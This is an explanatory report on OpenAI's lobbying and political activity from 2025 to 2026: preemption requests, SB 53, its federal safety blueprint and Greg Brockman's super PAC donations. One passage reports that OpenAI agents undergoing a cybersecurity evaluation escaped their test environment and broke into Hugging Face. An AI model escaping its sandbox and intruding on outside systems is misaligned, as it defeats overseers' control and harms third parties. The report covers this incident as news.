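# OpenAI's federal policy requests and political activity under the second Trump administration

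## What OpenAI asked the White House for in March 2025

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, the company and its leaders have become more involved in American politics. In March 2025, Chris Lehane, who runs its policy work, asked the White House to shield AI companies from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. He has since moved the company to asking for mandatory federal rules. Greg Brockman, its president, has become one of the largest donors to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. OpenAI's lawyers have subpoenaed nonprofits that criticised the company. Supporters and critics describe this conduct differently.

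OpenAI made its request in response to a public call for comments. On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the public what the plan should contain. Comments closed on March 15. The law firm Mintz (2025) reported 8,755 comments, and OSTP later published 10,068. According to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), individuals sent about 93 per cent of the published comments, most of them short, hostile and concerned with copyright. Organisations sent 721.

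OpenAI's comment centred on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. Just Security explains that when Congress expressly preempts state law, the statute usually specifies which kinds of state law it displaces, and courts determine the scope from that wording. A president's request alone cannot displace state AI laws. In early 2025 Congress had passed no general AI statute, and state legislators were introducing their own bills on subjects from deepfakes to biased algorithms.

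OpenAI named only one of those state measures, California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to protect those models from theft. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue developers who violated it. It covered frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which a handful of companies make. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, six months before OpenAI wrote to the White House.

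### A voluntary partnership in exchange for preemption

The 15-page submission that Lehane (2025) signed on March 13 contains five requests, the first of which is preemption. Lehane proposed a "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership" that the Commerce Department would oversee, working with the White House's AI adviser. The department might build it by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute, its unit for testing AI models, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Companies would then deal with one federal "front door" instead of several security and economic agencies.

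Companies of any size could join on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Participants would share what they were learning about risks and capabilities and give the government access "where appropriate". Testing facilities would be on the secure premises of federal agencies. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said the companies would work with the institute to review their models.

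In return, the government would share classified intelligence about threats with participating companies, protect the information they handed over and make it easier for them to get federal contracts. It would also give them liability protections, "including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI gave SB 1047 as an example of such regulation.

Only "participating companies" would get that protection. Preemption normally removes a state law for everyone, but under this proposal the law would still bind companies that didn't participate. The design is closer to a safe harbor, a rule that treats a company as meeting one law because it has joined another scheme. The word "including" leaves room for protection beyond state regulation, and Lehane set no limit on it.

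OpenAI's request described the relief it wanted from state law in both narrow and broad terms. One line covers only "regulations that focus on frontier model security", a small category, but the first paragraph describes the exchange as relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that state legislators had introduced that year, whatever their subject. Press reports mostly took up the broad version. Fortune (2025) wrote that the company wanted protection "from state-level AI bills", and Tech.co's *OpenAI Asks Trump for Relief From State AI Regulations* described an appeal to stop state measures that curtail innovation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides*, a commentary sympathetic to the company, also treated the request as one about state AI laws in general. These reports merged a complaint about state bills with a request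 about security regulations, though Lehane had already put the two side by side. The narrow version is still the better guide to what OpenAI sought in law, because a drafter in Congress could turn it into a statutory clause but could not do the same with relief from bills that had not passed.

OpenAI conceded in a footnote on the same page that preemption "will require an act of Congress". The White House could therefore open the testing office, share intelligence and ease contracting on its own authority, but it would have to ask Congress for preemption, the main benefit. In December 2025, a commentary in National Law Review contrasted the footnote with Trump's upcoming executive order on state AI laws.

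Dean Ball, a critic of state AI regulation who was then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told a reporter that OpenAI's idea "confuses me a little bit". The likely reason, judging by the article (reproduced in The Verge Today, 2025), is that Lehane offered no national framework to replace the state laws. A statute like SB 1047 obliges developers to act even when they would rather not, but a voluntary scheme lets them decline a test or leave just when the results threaten to delay a release.

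Lehane's design partly addresses this, since a company that left would lose its protection from state law. But that loss matters only if some state has a demanding law in force, and in March 2025 no state had one on frontier model security. Defenders can also argue that federal testers have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that state regulators lack, and that companies disclose more to an office that will not punish them for it. These are good reasons for the federal government to do the testing, but weaker reasons for removing a state's duties before any federal duty exists.

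### The argument from competition with China

Lehane based the case for preemption on national security. He argued that state laws help China because they burden American AI companies while Chinese companies largely escape them, and because the American lead is narrow.

Lehane wrote that state laws "could impose burdensome compliance requirements" and might reduce the quality of training data, and noted that some follow the European Union's AI regulation. The evidence offered was the number of bills, which is a poor measure of law in force because many bills never pass. The count was 781 in early March and 893 by the end of the month, but neither figure shows how many bills became law, how many concerned frontier models, or what compliance would cost.

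The better defence of the count is that it measures uncertainty, since a developer must plan for laws that may pass. Even one large state's law can affect a model sold nationwide, because a company that trains a single model for the whole country may have to build it to the strictest state's rules. Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, gave a firmer example in comments to OSTP that Just Security collected. It said that companies already have to comply with many differing state privacy laws at once, which the industry calls a patchwork. But privacy laws apply to a very wide range of businesses, while SB 1047 would have applied to a few developers with very large budgets. That also makes it hard to see how preempting such laws would help the start-ups that Lehane mentioned.

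Lehane's argument that Chinese companies escape state laws is that these laws "are easier to enforce with domestic AI companies". This is plausible, particularly for models such as those of China's DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run without dealing with the developer. But a federal rule would be about as hard to enforce in China as a Californian one, so by itself this is an argument against any binding rules and gives no reason to prefer federal ones. The reply is that the federal government has tools the states lack, including export controls, intelligence agencies and the power to keep foreign products out of government systems. Chinese developers also face rules at home. Lehane himself complained that DeepSeek is "state-controlled" and must meet official demands for user data.

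Lehane took DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as proof that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He rated R1 as at best on par with several American models, which supports the claim as far as one release can, but he gave no measure of the lead in months or computing power. Two of the Chinese advantages he listed, the government's ability to marshal money and energy and its influence over countries that need infrastructure, have nothing to do with American state law. OpenAI could fairly answer that the United States can change its own laws but not how China spends its money, and that even a short delay matters in a close race.

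The weakest step in the argument is the claim that state rules would cause such a delay. Lehane didn't estimate the delay, and elsewhere in the letter he wrote of "hundreds of billions of dollars" waiting to be invested in AI infrastructure. A written safety plan costs little by comparison. Open-ended liability is a more serious concern, and Lehane does complain in the letter about uncertainty from state liability regimes.

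Security rules may also help the United States compete with China. *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard working paper on the submissions (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), reports that OpenAI's rival Anthropic warned OSTP that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". If that is right, a law that makes developers guard their models protects the American lead. OpenAI's best response would be that the federal government is better placed than California to write such a law. That is persuasive, but it is an argument for a binding federal standard, which OpenAI was not asking for in March 2025.

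### The other four requests

On export controls, Lehane asked the administration to keep the three-tier structure of the Biden-era "AI diffusion rule", which governed countries' access to American AI chips, and to move more countries into the top tier. Countries that committed to "democratic AI principles" could qualify and would no longer face caps on how much computing power they could buy. China and a few countries aligned with it would remain shut out. The stated aim, both commercial and strategic, was to get as much of the world as possible to build on American systems.

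The copyright request concerned fair use, the American legal doctrine that permits some uses of protected works without the owner's consent. OpenAI holds that training a model on copyrighted text is fair use because the model learns patterns and does not reproduce works for the public. Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". He also asked the government to resist foreign copyright rules, open up more of its own data and weigh in on "ongoing litigation" where it saw principles at risk. OpenAI was a defendant in some of that litigation. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, told OSTP that developers were taking publishers' material without permission and proposed licensing instead.

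OpenAI wanted public money and faster permits for infrastructure. It backed a sovereign wealth fund, tax credits, loans and government commitments to buy computing power. It also proposed a National Transmission Highway Act for power lines, fibre and gas pipelines, as well as "AI Economic Zones" with exemptions from environmental review. Lehane suggested requiring AI companies to supply computing power to public universities, although the other proposals favoured voluntary measures.

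Lehane called the use of AI in federal agencies "unacceptably low" and blamed slow accreditation. The letter claimed that security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice. The faster approval process it proposed could favour American companies whose own model ranked in the top 20 of a recognised test, a criterion that suits OpenAI and few others. The letter also asked the government to speed up security clearances for AI laboratories and to fund custom models trained on classified data.

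### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23. As IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out, its recommendations do not bind federal agencies, unlike the three executive orders that Trump signed alongside it. Four of OpenAI's five requests have some counterpart in the plan.

| OpenAI's request | Outcome | In the Plan | Missing from the Plan |
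|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership and preemption | Partly adopted | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers; agencies weigh a state's AI rules when they award funds | A preemption statute; liability protection |
| Export controls | Partly adopted | Packages of American chips, models and software for allies; new controls on parts of chipmaking machines | The three tiers of countries |
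| Copyright | Absent | Wider access to some federal data, but nothing on copyright | Any position on fair use |
| Infrastructure | Partly adopted | Exemptions from environmental review for data centres; federal land; training for electricians and other trades | The wealth fund, tax credits and purchase commitments; the transmission act |
| Government adoption | Partly adopted | Frontier models for federal staff whose work could benefit; a shared procurement system; secure data centres | Faster accreditation; quicker clearances for AI laboratories |

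The two documents match most closely on permits, where both call for "categorical exclusions" that spare data centres a full environmental review. On state law, the White House's approach differed from Lehane's. It wrote that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations", but that Washington should not interfere with states' rights to pass "prudent laws". It told agencies to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" in funding decisions, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to evaluate whether state AI rules obstruct its work. Congress had just declined to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, so Tech Policy Press called this approach a "soft moratorium".

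Withholding funding is a broader approach than OpenAI's narrow request because it can affect any state AI law. It is also weaker, because a state can keep its law if it accepts the loss of money. The FCC route is doubtful for the reason given in Lehane's footnote. TechFreedom, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, says the commission has no statutory authority to preempt state AI laws. A group of state attorneys general takes the same view in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

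In a speech at the Plan's launch, Trump called for "a federal rule and regulation", so the missing statute does not imply a refusal. Ball quotes Trump's words with approval in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*.

The White House came close to OpenAI's wording on voluntary testing. But for laboratories that order synthetic DNA with federal research money, it recommended compulsory screening with enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation".

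In an October 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) said it "was pleased" to see the Plan recognise AI's importance to the national interest. None of this shows that OpenAI shaped the Plan, because many others had asked for the same things. Google wanted the government to "preempt a chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, TechTarget reported. Carvão and colleagues found similar requests from Meta and from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst. IFP counted 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure across all the comments, with exclusions from environmental review among the common themes. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also wanted to reshape the AI Safety Institute, asking the administration to "preserve but refocus" it.

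OpenAI may also have been following the administration's lead. Lehane quoted Trump and Vice President JD Vance on the first page and endorsed infrastructure financing "already proposed by this Administration". He told a reporter that officials had been "incredibly accessible", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. That remark is evidence only of access. Stronger evidence of influence would be a proposal in the Plan that only OpenAI had made, but OpenAI's more distinctive ideas, such as preemption as a reward for joining a federal scheme, are missing. Dean Ball, who was the Plan's main staff drafter according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, had found the preemption idea puzzling in March.

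Anthropic, also a frontier developer, answered the same call without asking for preemption, and neither Carvão and colleagues nor Just Security list it among the supporters of displacing state law. This does not mean that Anthropic defended state regulation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, came closer to doing so when it pointed to the work state legislatures were already doing on fairness. Anthropic and OpenAI differed in what they wanted from the federal government. Anthropic asked it to keep the AI Safety Institute and establish it in statute, and said that if evidence showed critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems". OpenAI proposed voluntary participation, with relief from state regulation for companies that took part.

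## How OpenAI's position on state and federal rules changed

Lehane offered the White House a voluntary partnership. He then asked California to excuse OpenAI from most of the state's main AI safety law, came to support that law, and later asked the state to make it stricter. Eighteen months after his offer to the White House, he was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules.

### Lehane and his policy team

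Lehane spent most of his career in political campaigns and crisis communications. In the Clinton White House he coined the phrase "vast right-wing conspiracy" and worked to discredit the president's investigators. He later helped Airbnb resist local housing rules and set up Fairshake, the super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry attacked unfriendly candidates in 2024. According to Lapowsky's *The "guerilla warrior" who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lehane advised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, joined the company early the next year, and took charge of global policy in August 2024.

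OpenAI once favoured tighter regulation than anything Lehane proposed in March 2025. In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate hearing that the government license companies that develop large language models, but he has since backed away from that position. A former employee told Lapowsky that by the time of the fight over SB 1047 the policy team was behaving "like a bulldog". OpenAI says it opposed the bill before Lehane took over policy, and its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois credits him with "substantive solutions".

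Lehane's team includes Ann O'Leary, formerly Governor Newsom's chief of staff. OpenAI opened its first lobbying office in Washington in May 2026, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, and *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) reported further growth in the policy team that September. The company's reported spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Those figures exclude state lobbying and reflect little of the team's work on public letters and blueprints, which cover many subjects. In October 2025, for example, Lehane (2025) urged OSTP to aim for 100 gigawatts of new electricity capacity a year.

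### SB 53 and the request for deemed compliance

A letter about California's SB 53 shows most clearly what OpenAI wanted from the states in 2025. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes human control. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Serious incidents must be reported within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

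Lehane (2025) sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, on August 11, 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. Without naming SB 53, he asked California to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework," such as the European Union's Code of Practice for AI, or entered a "safety-oriented agreement" with a federal agency. He had proposed the same approach, deemed compliance, to the White House in March.

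OpenAI already met one condition and was about to meet the other. Lehane wrote in the letter that the company had announced a week earlier that it intended to sign the Code, and that it had formally committed to evaluations with CAISI. If California had adopted his clause as written, OpenAI would have complied with SB 53 from the first day without publishing a framework under state law or reporting any incidents to the state.

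The Code is a reasonable substitute for some of SB 53. It sets out how companies can meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and signatories have to write safety frameworks and report serious incidents. But they report to European officials, and much of what they submit stays private. A CAISI agreement is a much weaker substitute, because it is voluntary and covers testing. Lehane joined the two options with "or", so a CAISI agreement alone would be enough. His wording also counted a company as compliant if it signed a commitment, without mentioning whether it had to keep that commitment.

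Lehane cited federal testers' access to classified information and also argued that the Code "already creates requirements similar to many being contemplated in California". The requirements do overlap, and duplicate paperwork wastes effort. California could have accepted a company's European framework as its state filing, which would have avoided the duplication and still let the state enforce the framework. The law Newsom signed that September allows something similar only for incident reports, where state officials may accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict as California's.

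OpenAI later said that it "did not oppose" SB 53, and Lehane wrote that the company had "worked to improve" it. Nathan Calvin wrote that he laughed out loud at Lehane's post. Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that supported the bill and that OpenAI subpoenaed.

OpenAI's statement is defensible if opposing a bill means asking lawmakers to defeat it. Lehane did not request a veto in his letter, whereas in 2024 the company had pressed Newsom to veto SB 1047. But a company can also oppose a bill by seeking an amendment that removes its own duties, and if it succeeds, it doesn't need a veto. By that measure, OpenAI opposed SB 53. The law covers only a handful of developers, and Lehane's clause would have exempted one of the largest from nearly all of its new requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI "lobbied against the legislation". That is closer to what happened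 than the company's own account, but it omits OpenAI's willingness to see an amended bill pass.

### Why the route through Washington stalled

In a post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years, and Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had supported the idea. The Senate voted 99-1 on July 1 to remove this moratorium from the bill. Both Republicans and Democrats objected to displacing state protections, including those for children, without federal rules to replace them.

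Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. But the task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law, and the funding threat has the same weakness as the one in the Action Plan. The order also directed Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

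Congress remained deadlocked. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that by May 2026 the industry's push for federal legislation was "foundering", while state legislators had introduced hundreds of new AI bills and governors had signed dozens.

### Reverse federalism

Lehane told Politico that he had a different plan, which he called reverse federalism. OpenAI would persuade a few large states to pass matching safety laws, creating a national standard in practice that Congress could later adopt. He modeled it on data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed none. Privacy advocates regard those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because they prevent individuals from suing.

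Lehane argued that Democratic states were going to regulate AI anyway and that the only open question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He focused on governors. New York Governor Kathy Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act, a frontier safety bill, to closely resemble SB 53, and Lehane praised her for harmonising the two. Calvin told Politico that OpenAI had watered the bill down. A spokesperson for California Governor Newsom denied that one company had engineered his decisions.

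The criticism applies less well to Illinois. In April 2026 OpenAI was backing a bill there that, according to Gizmodo's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Cold War Comes to Illinois*, would have protected it from liability for large-scale harm. A month later it endorsed SB 315, which requires outside audits in addition to what the California and New York laws require. Calvin had expected the company to push for a copy of those laws without audits. He called its support for SB 315 "a deliberate reset" and said what came before had looked "reactive and haphazard".

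Anthropic has backed successively stricter state bills. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature's final vote. In Illinois, it lobbied against the liability bill and supported a rival measure (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). If each state goes further than the last, Congress has stronger laws to copy and some evidence of how they work. OpenAI prefers that states match one another, which lowers companies' compliance costs, but then the first law to pass tends to determine how strict the rest are.

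In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states in July 2026 against "policy creep" beyond the elements that California, New York and Illinois shared. He also wanted states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Within six weeks, OpenAI was asking California to go beyond those shared elements.

### The requests of 2026

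OpenAI published its terms for a federal law on June 2, 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The company asked Congress to build on the three state measures by requiring safety frameworks, annual outside audits, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). OpenAI had backed a liability shield in Illinois in April, but it now wrote that the federal law should not provide "blanket safe harbors".

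The largest change from March 2025 was that developers of the most capable models would have to let CAISI evaluate those models before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but it would not "approve or block deployments". The requirement would begin only when CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and if CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response, so the public could see if it had ignored a warning.

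OpenAI proposed that Congress preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks" once the federal framework was "in place". The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, pointed out that lawmakers can enact preemption at once, while CAISI would need years to develop test methods and certify assessors. States could lose their laws before the federal system worked. OpenAI's wording prevents this only if Congress reads "in place" to mean that CAISI is already doing that work. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the exchange deserved serious consideration if penalties could force compliance and preemption covered only matters the federal law addressed.

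Dean Ball supported the decision not to give CAISI a veto because he thought testing by a civilian agency using mostly unclassified methods would not turn into a licensing system. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed a regime modelled on aviation safety eight days after the blueprint, in which the government could block or reverse a release.

The administration was already using a similar power informally. That same month, Trump signed an order creating nominally voluntary reviews of new models, and the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved, Semafor reported. A compulsory test with a deadline and no veto might have left OpenAI freer to release its models than these informal controls did.

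In July, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 21, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for incidents such as break-ins, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said publicly that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it was asking the state to impose burdens on its competitors that it already had.

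On September 9 Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to pass it before adjourning. He wanted governments to set "shared safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had passed:

| Bill | What it would do |
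|---|---|
| SB 813 | Set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks |
| AB 1405 | Register AI auditors and set standards for their independence |
| SB 1119 | Require age checks, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use |
| AB 1864 | Make companies that synthesise genes follow federal screening standards |

Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before. He wrote that all four were on their way to Newsom, but The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that Newsom had signed two of them the day before, without identifying which. The endorsements came after the legislature had voted, and perhaps after Newsom had signed two of the bills, which limits how much they could have helped.

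On November 1, just before the midterm elections, Lehane said in *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) that OpenAI would propose "speed limits", meaning mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems. OpenAI would press Congress on them in the weeks before new members took their seats. He did not want the limits to apply to building computing power. *OpenAI’s policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day on a memo in which Lehane warned that backing a moratorium on data centres could become the equivalent of the 2002 vote for war in Iraq.

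On November 30 Altman and Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They addressed the proposal to other laboratories, so, unlike the June and September requests, it would depend on voluntary agreement unless Congress took it up.

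| | March 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for every company | Mandatory for developers of the most capable models; the November 30 limits would rest on agreement among laboratories |
| Who evaluates | A reshaped US AI Safety Institute | CAISI before release, with outside auditors and assessors |
| Who can stop a release | The developer | The developer; Altman and Brockman named no enforcer for the November 30 limits |
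| What happens to state law | Companies that join escape state rules on frontier model security | Congress preempts state laws on the same frontier risks once federal rules are in place; until then OpenAI supports state safety laws |

### Why the position changed

Lehane attributes the change to new evidence about risk. He wrote in September that OpenAI had reconsidered the California bills because of a "recent jump in capabilities". The August request supports him, since the monitoring OpenAI asked for addresses the failure it had just had. But the company had endorsed audits in Illinois and published its blueprint before the break-in at Hugging Face. It did cite early signs in the blueprint that AI was speeding up AI development, so worry about risk may have played a part by then. The politics had also changed. Congress had refused to block state laws, and in polling that Lehane cited in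 his November memo, 53 per cent of voters wanted AI development to continue with stronger safeguards.

Others suspect that OpenAI wants rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the August proposals could create a "moat" around established developers, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. OpenAI's proposals mostly exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties start at $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wanted federal rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. A company approaching that group would still face new costs just as it became a serious competitor. OpenAI also wanted to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would favour companies with established ties to the testers. The proposals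 could plausibly give OpenAI an advantage over rivals, but the exemptions make it unlikely that this was their main purpose.

OpenAI's pursuit of a single national rulebook explains more of the record. Lehane sought preemption in March 2025, asked California in August to create "a national model for states to follow", and told Politico that matching state laws would produce the standards OpenAI had "originally called for at the federal level". The company could therefore lobby against strict state bills and later promote state laws without changing its goal. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the constant is "who holds the pen", meaning that OpenAI supports rules it can shape. This argument fits New York better than it fits the California bills that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse.

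Greater risk and public pressure probably both contributed to OpenAI requesting stricter rules, but the timing does not show how much each mattered. A wish for uniformity cannot explain the added strictness, because a weak national law would be just as uniform. Throughout this period, OpenAI's proposals left the decision to release a model with the developer.

In practice, a national rulebook also needs a president willing to sign it. In July 2025, Trump called for a single federal rule. On November 19, 2026, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. He and OpenAI both want to override state AI laws, but OpenAI now wants Congress to replace them with the kind of binding rules that Trump says he opposes.

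## Greg Brockman's donations and the question of whose money it is

In the autumn of 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports a national AI framework that would override state rules. Critics often treat the gifts as OpenAI's own, but the company says they were personal.

### Company money, personal money and lobbying

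Super PACs appeared soon after the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, according to the news site NOTUS. They may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with a campaign, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Advocacy nonprofits face looser rules. According to NOTUS, they can run advertisements about a candidate's record on AI without naming their donors, provided they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat".

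Super PAC filings list a company's gift under the company's name and an executive's gift under the executive's name, even when the executive's fortune consists of company shares. Companies also pay lobbyists to argue their case to officials, and they report that spending separately to Congress. OpenAI spent roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. The Brockmans gave almost 17 times as much to the two super PACs, in their own names.

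### What the Brockmans paid and pledged

Greg and Anna Brockman each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million in September 2025, according to federal records cited by Market Realist. The trade site Everything-PR dates the gift to September 12. MAGA Inc. raised $102 million in the second half of that year, including $20 million from the operator of Crypto.com, according to Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). The Brockmans' combined $25 million was nearly a quarter of the total.

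Brockman and his wife gave Leading the Future only half of what it had announced. The super PAC had said the couple would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. Stan (2026) writes in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that the 2026 money did not arrive in either of the year's first two quarters. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff on Slack that he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time". Some press reports have overstated the gifts. In August, Fortune (2026) wrote that each spouse had given MAGA Inc. $25 million and that the couple had given Leading the Future $50 million. The couple's combined gifts were $25 million to each group.

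Neither had given on this scale before. Brockman's largest earlier federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. Wired put the figure at $5,400. Both may be right, because a donor could then give a candidate up to $2,700 each for the primary and the general election.

In May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion. The $50 million that he and his wife gave is about one six-hundredth of that, although shares in a private company are harder to spend than cash. Describing the donations as personal does not fully separate them from OpenAI's interests, because Brockman's own financial interest in AI policy largely coincides with the company's. A law that reduced OpenAI's value by one per cent would cost him about $300 million on paper.

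Brockman wrote on X that he had started "getting involved politically" in 2025, Field reported in *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*. In an interview with Wired, he presented himself as an apolitical founder who wanted AI to benefit everyone, which he called "the most important thing". According to Gizmodo, he wanted to encourage government support for AI at a time of bad publicity, and he would not comment on Trump's immigration enforcement.

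This explains the gift to Leading the Future, which works only on AI, better than the gift to MAGA Inc. A MAGA Inc. spokesperson quoted by Fox News talked about safe streets, the economy and the cost of living, so a donor who cares only about AI also helps fund that wider agenda.

### OpenAI's links to Leading the Future

In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on June 1, 2026, OpenAI said that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign and had no employee-funded political committee. It said that Brockman was involved with Leading the Future in a "personal capacity" and that OpenAI did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations".

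Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) appears to contradict this. It says that AI developers "like OpenAI and Anthropic", together with individuals including Altman and Brockman, have given over $180 million to industry super PACs and nonprofits, but it gives no separate figure for OpenAI. In May, the organisation, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, filed an FEC complaint about the super PACs in Leading the Future's network and attributed their money to investors including "the leaders of OpenAI". The earlier wording fits the filings better. Although Anthropic did give company money, the known gifts on OpenAI's side came from the Brockmans.

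A nonprofit could still have received OpenAI money without the public learning of it. Nathan Leamer, executive director of Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, told a reporter by text message that four entities funded the project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say". Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* published the messages and two denials. A spokesperson for Leading the Future said that no group in the network had ever received OpenAI money, and OpenAI said that neither it nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI.

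Leamer may have used OpenAI's name to mean its president, Brockman, who donated to Leading the Future, which funds Leamer's group. That reading fits both denials, but it would also mean that someone inside the network thought of Brockman's gift as OpenAI's. Build American AI's donor list would settle the matter, but the law does not require the group to publish it.

Lehane had a part in founding Leading the Future. OpenAI's spokesperson confirmed that the network's founders "consulted" him when they set it up in 2025, but said he had no current involvement. According to Transformer, people in AI policy circles believe he also picked Josh Vlasto, one of the super PAC's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked, but that doesn't confirm it. Lehane told Wired he had advised Brockman on political giving only "in a very general way".

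The claims about funding and control in OpenAI's June statement may all be true, but the statement does not mention that the company's head of policy had advised on creating a group that lobbies on the company's main policy question.

OpenAI employees had pushed for the statement. At a tense meeting in May, they asked Lehane to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC, one of them told Transformer. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and added, "I really dislike a lot of things I've heard about LTF." Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote in his Slack message that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction the super PAC had become. In July, a group of employees pledged more than $200,000 in total to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan.

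Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff with the reversal. Brockman's words support that account, since he mentioned the distraction and the end of his giving together. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, told Inc. (2026) that contributions by top executives "can pose a serious risk to a company". OpenAI's trouble with its staff is an example, even though the money was legally Brockman's.

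### How Leading the Future spent its money

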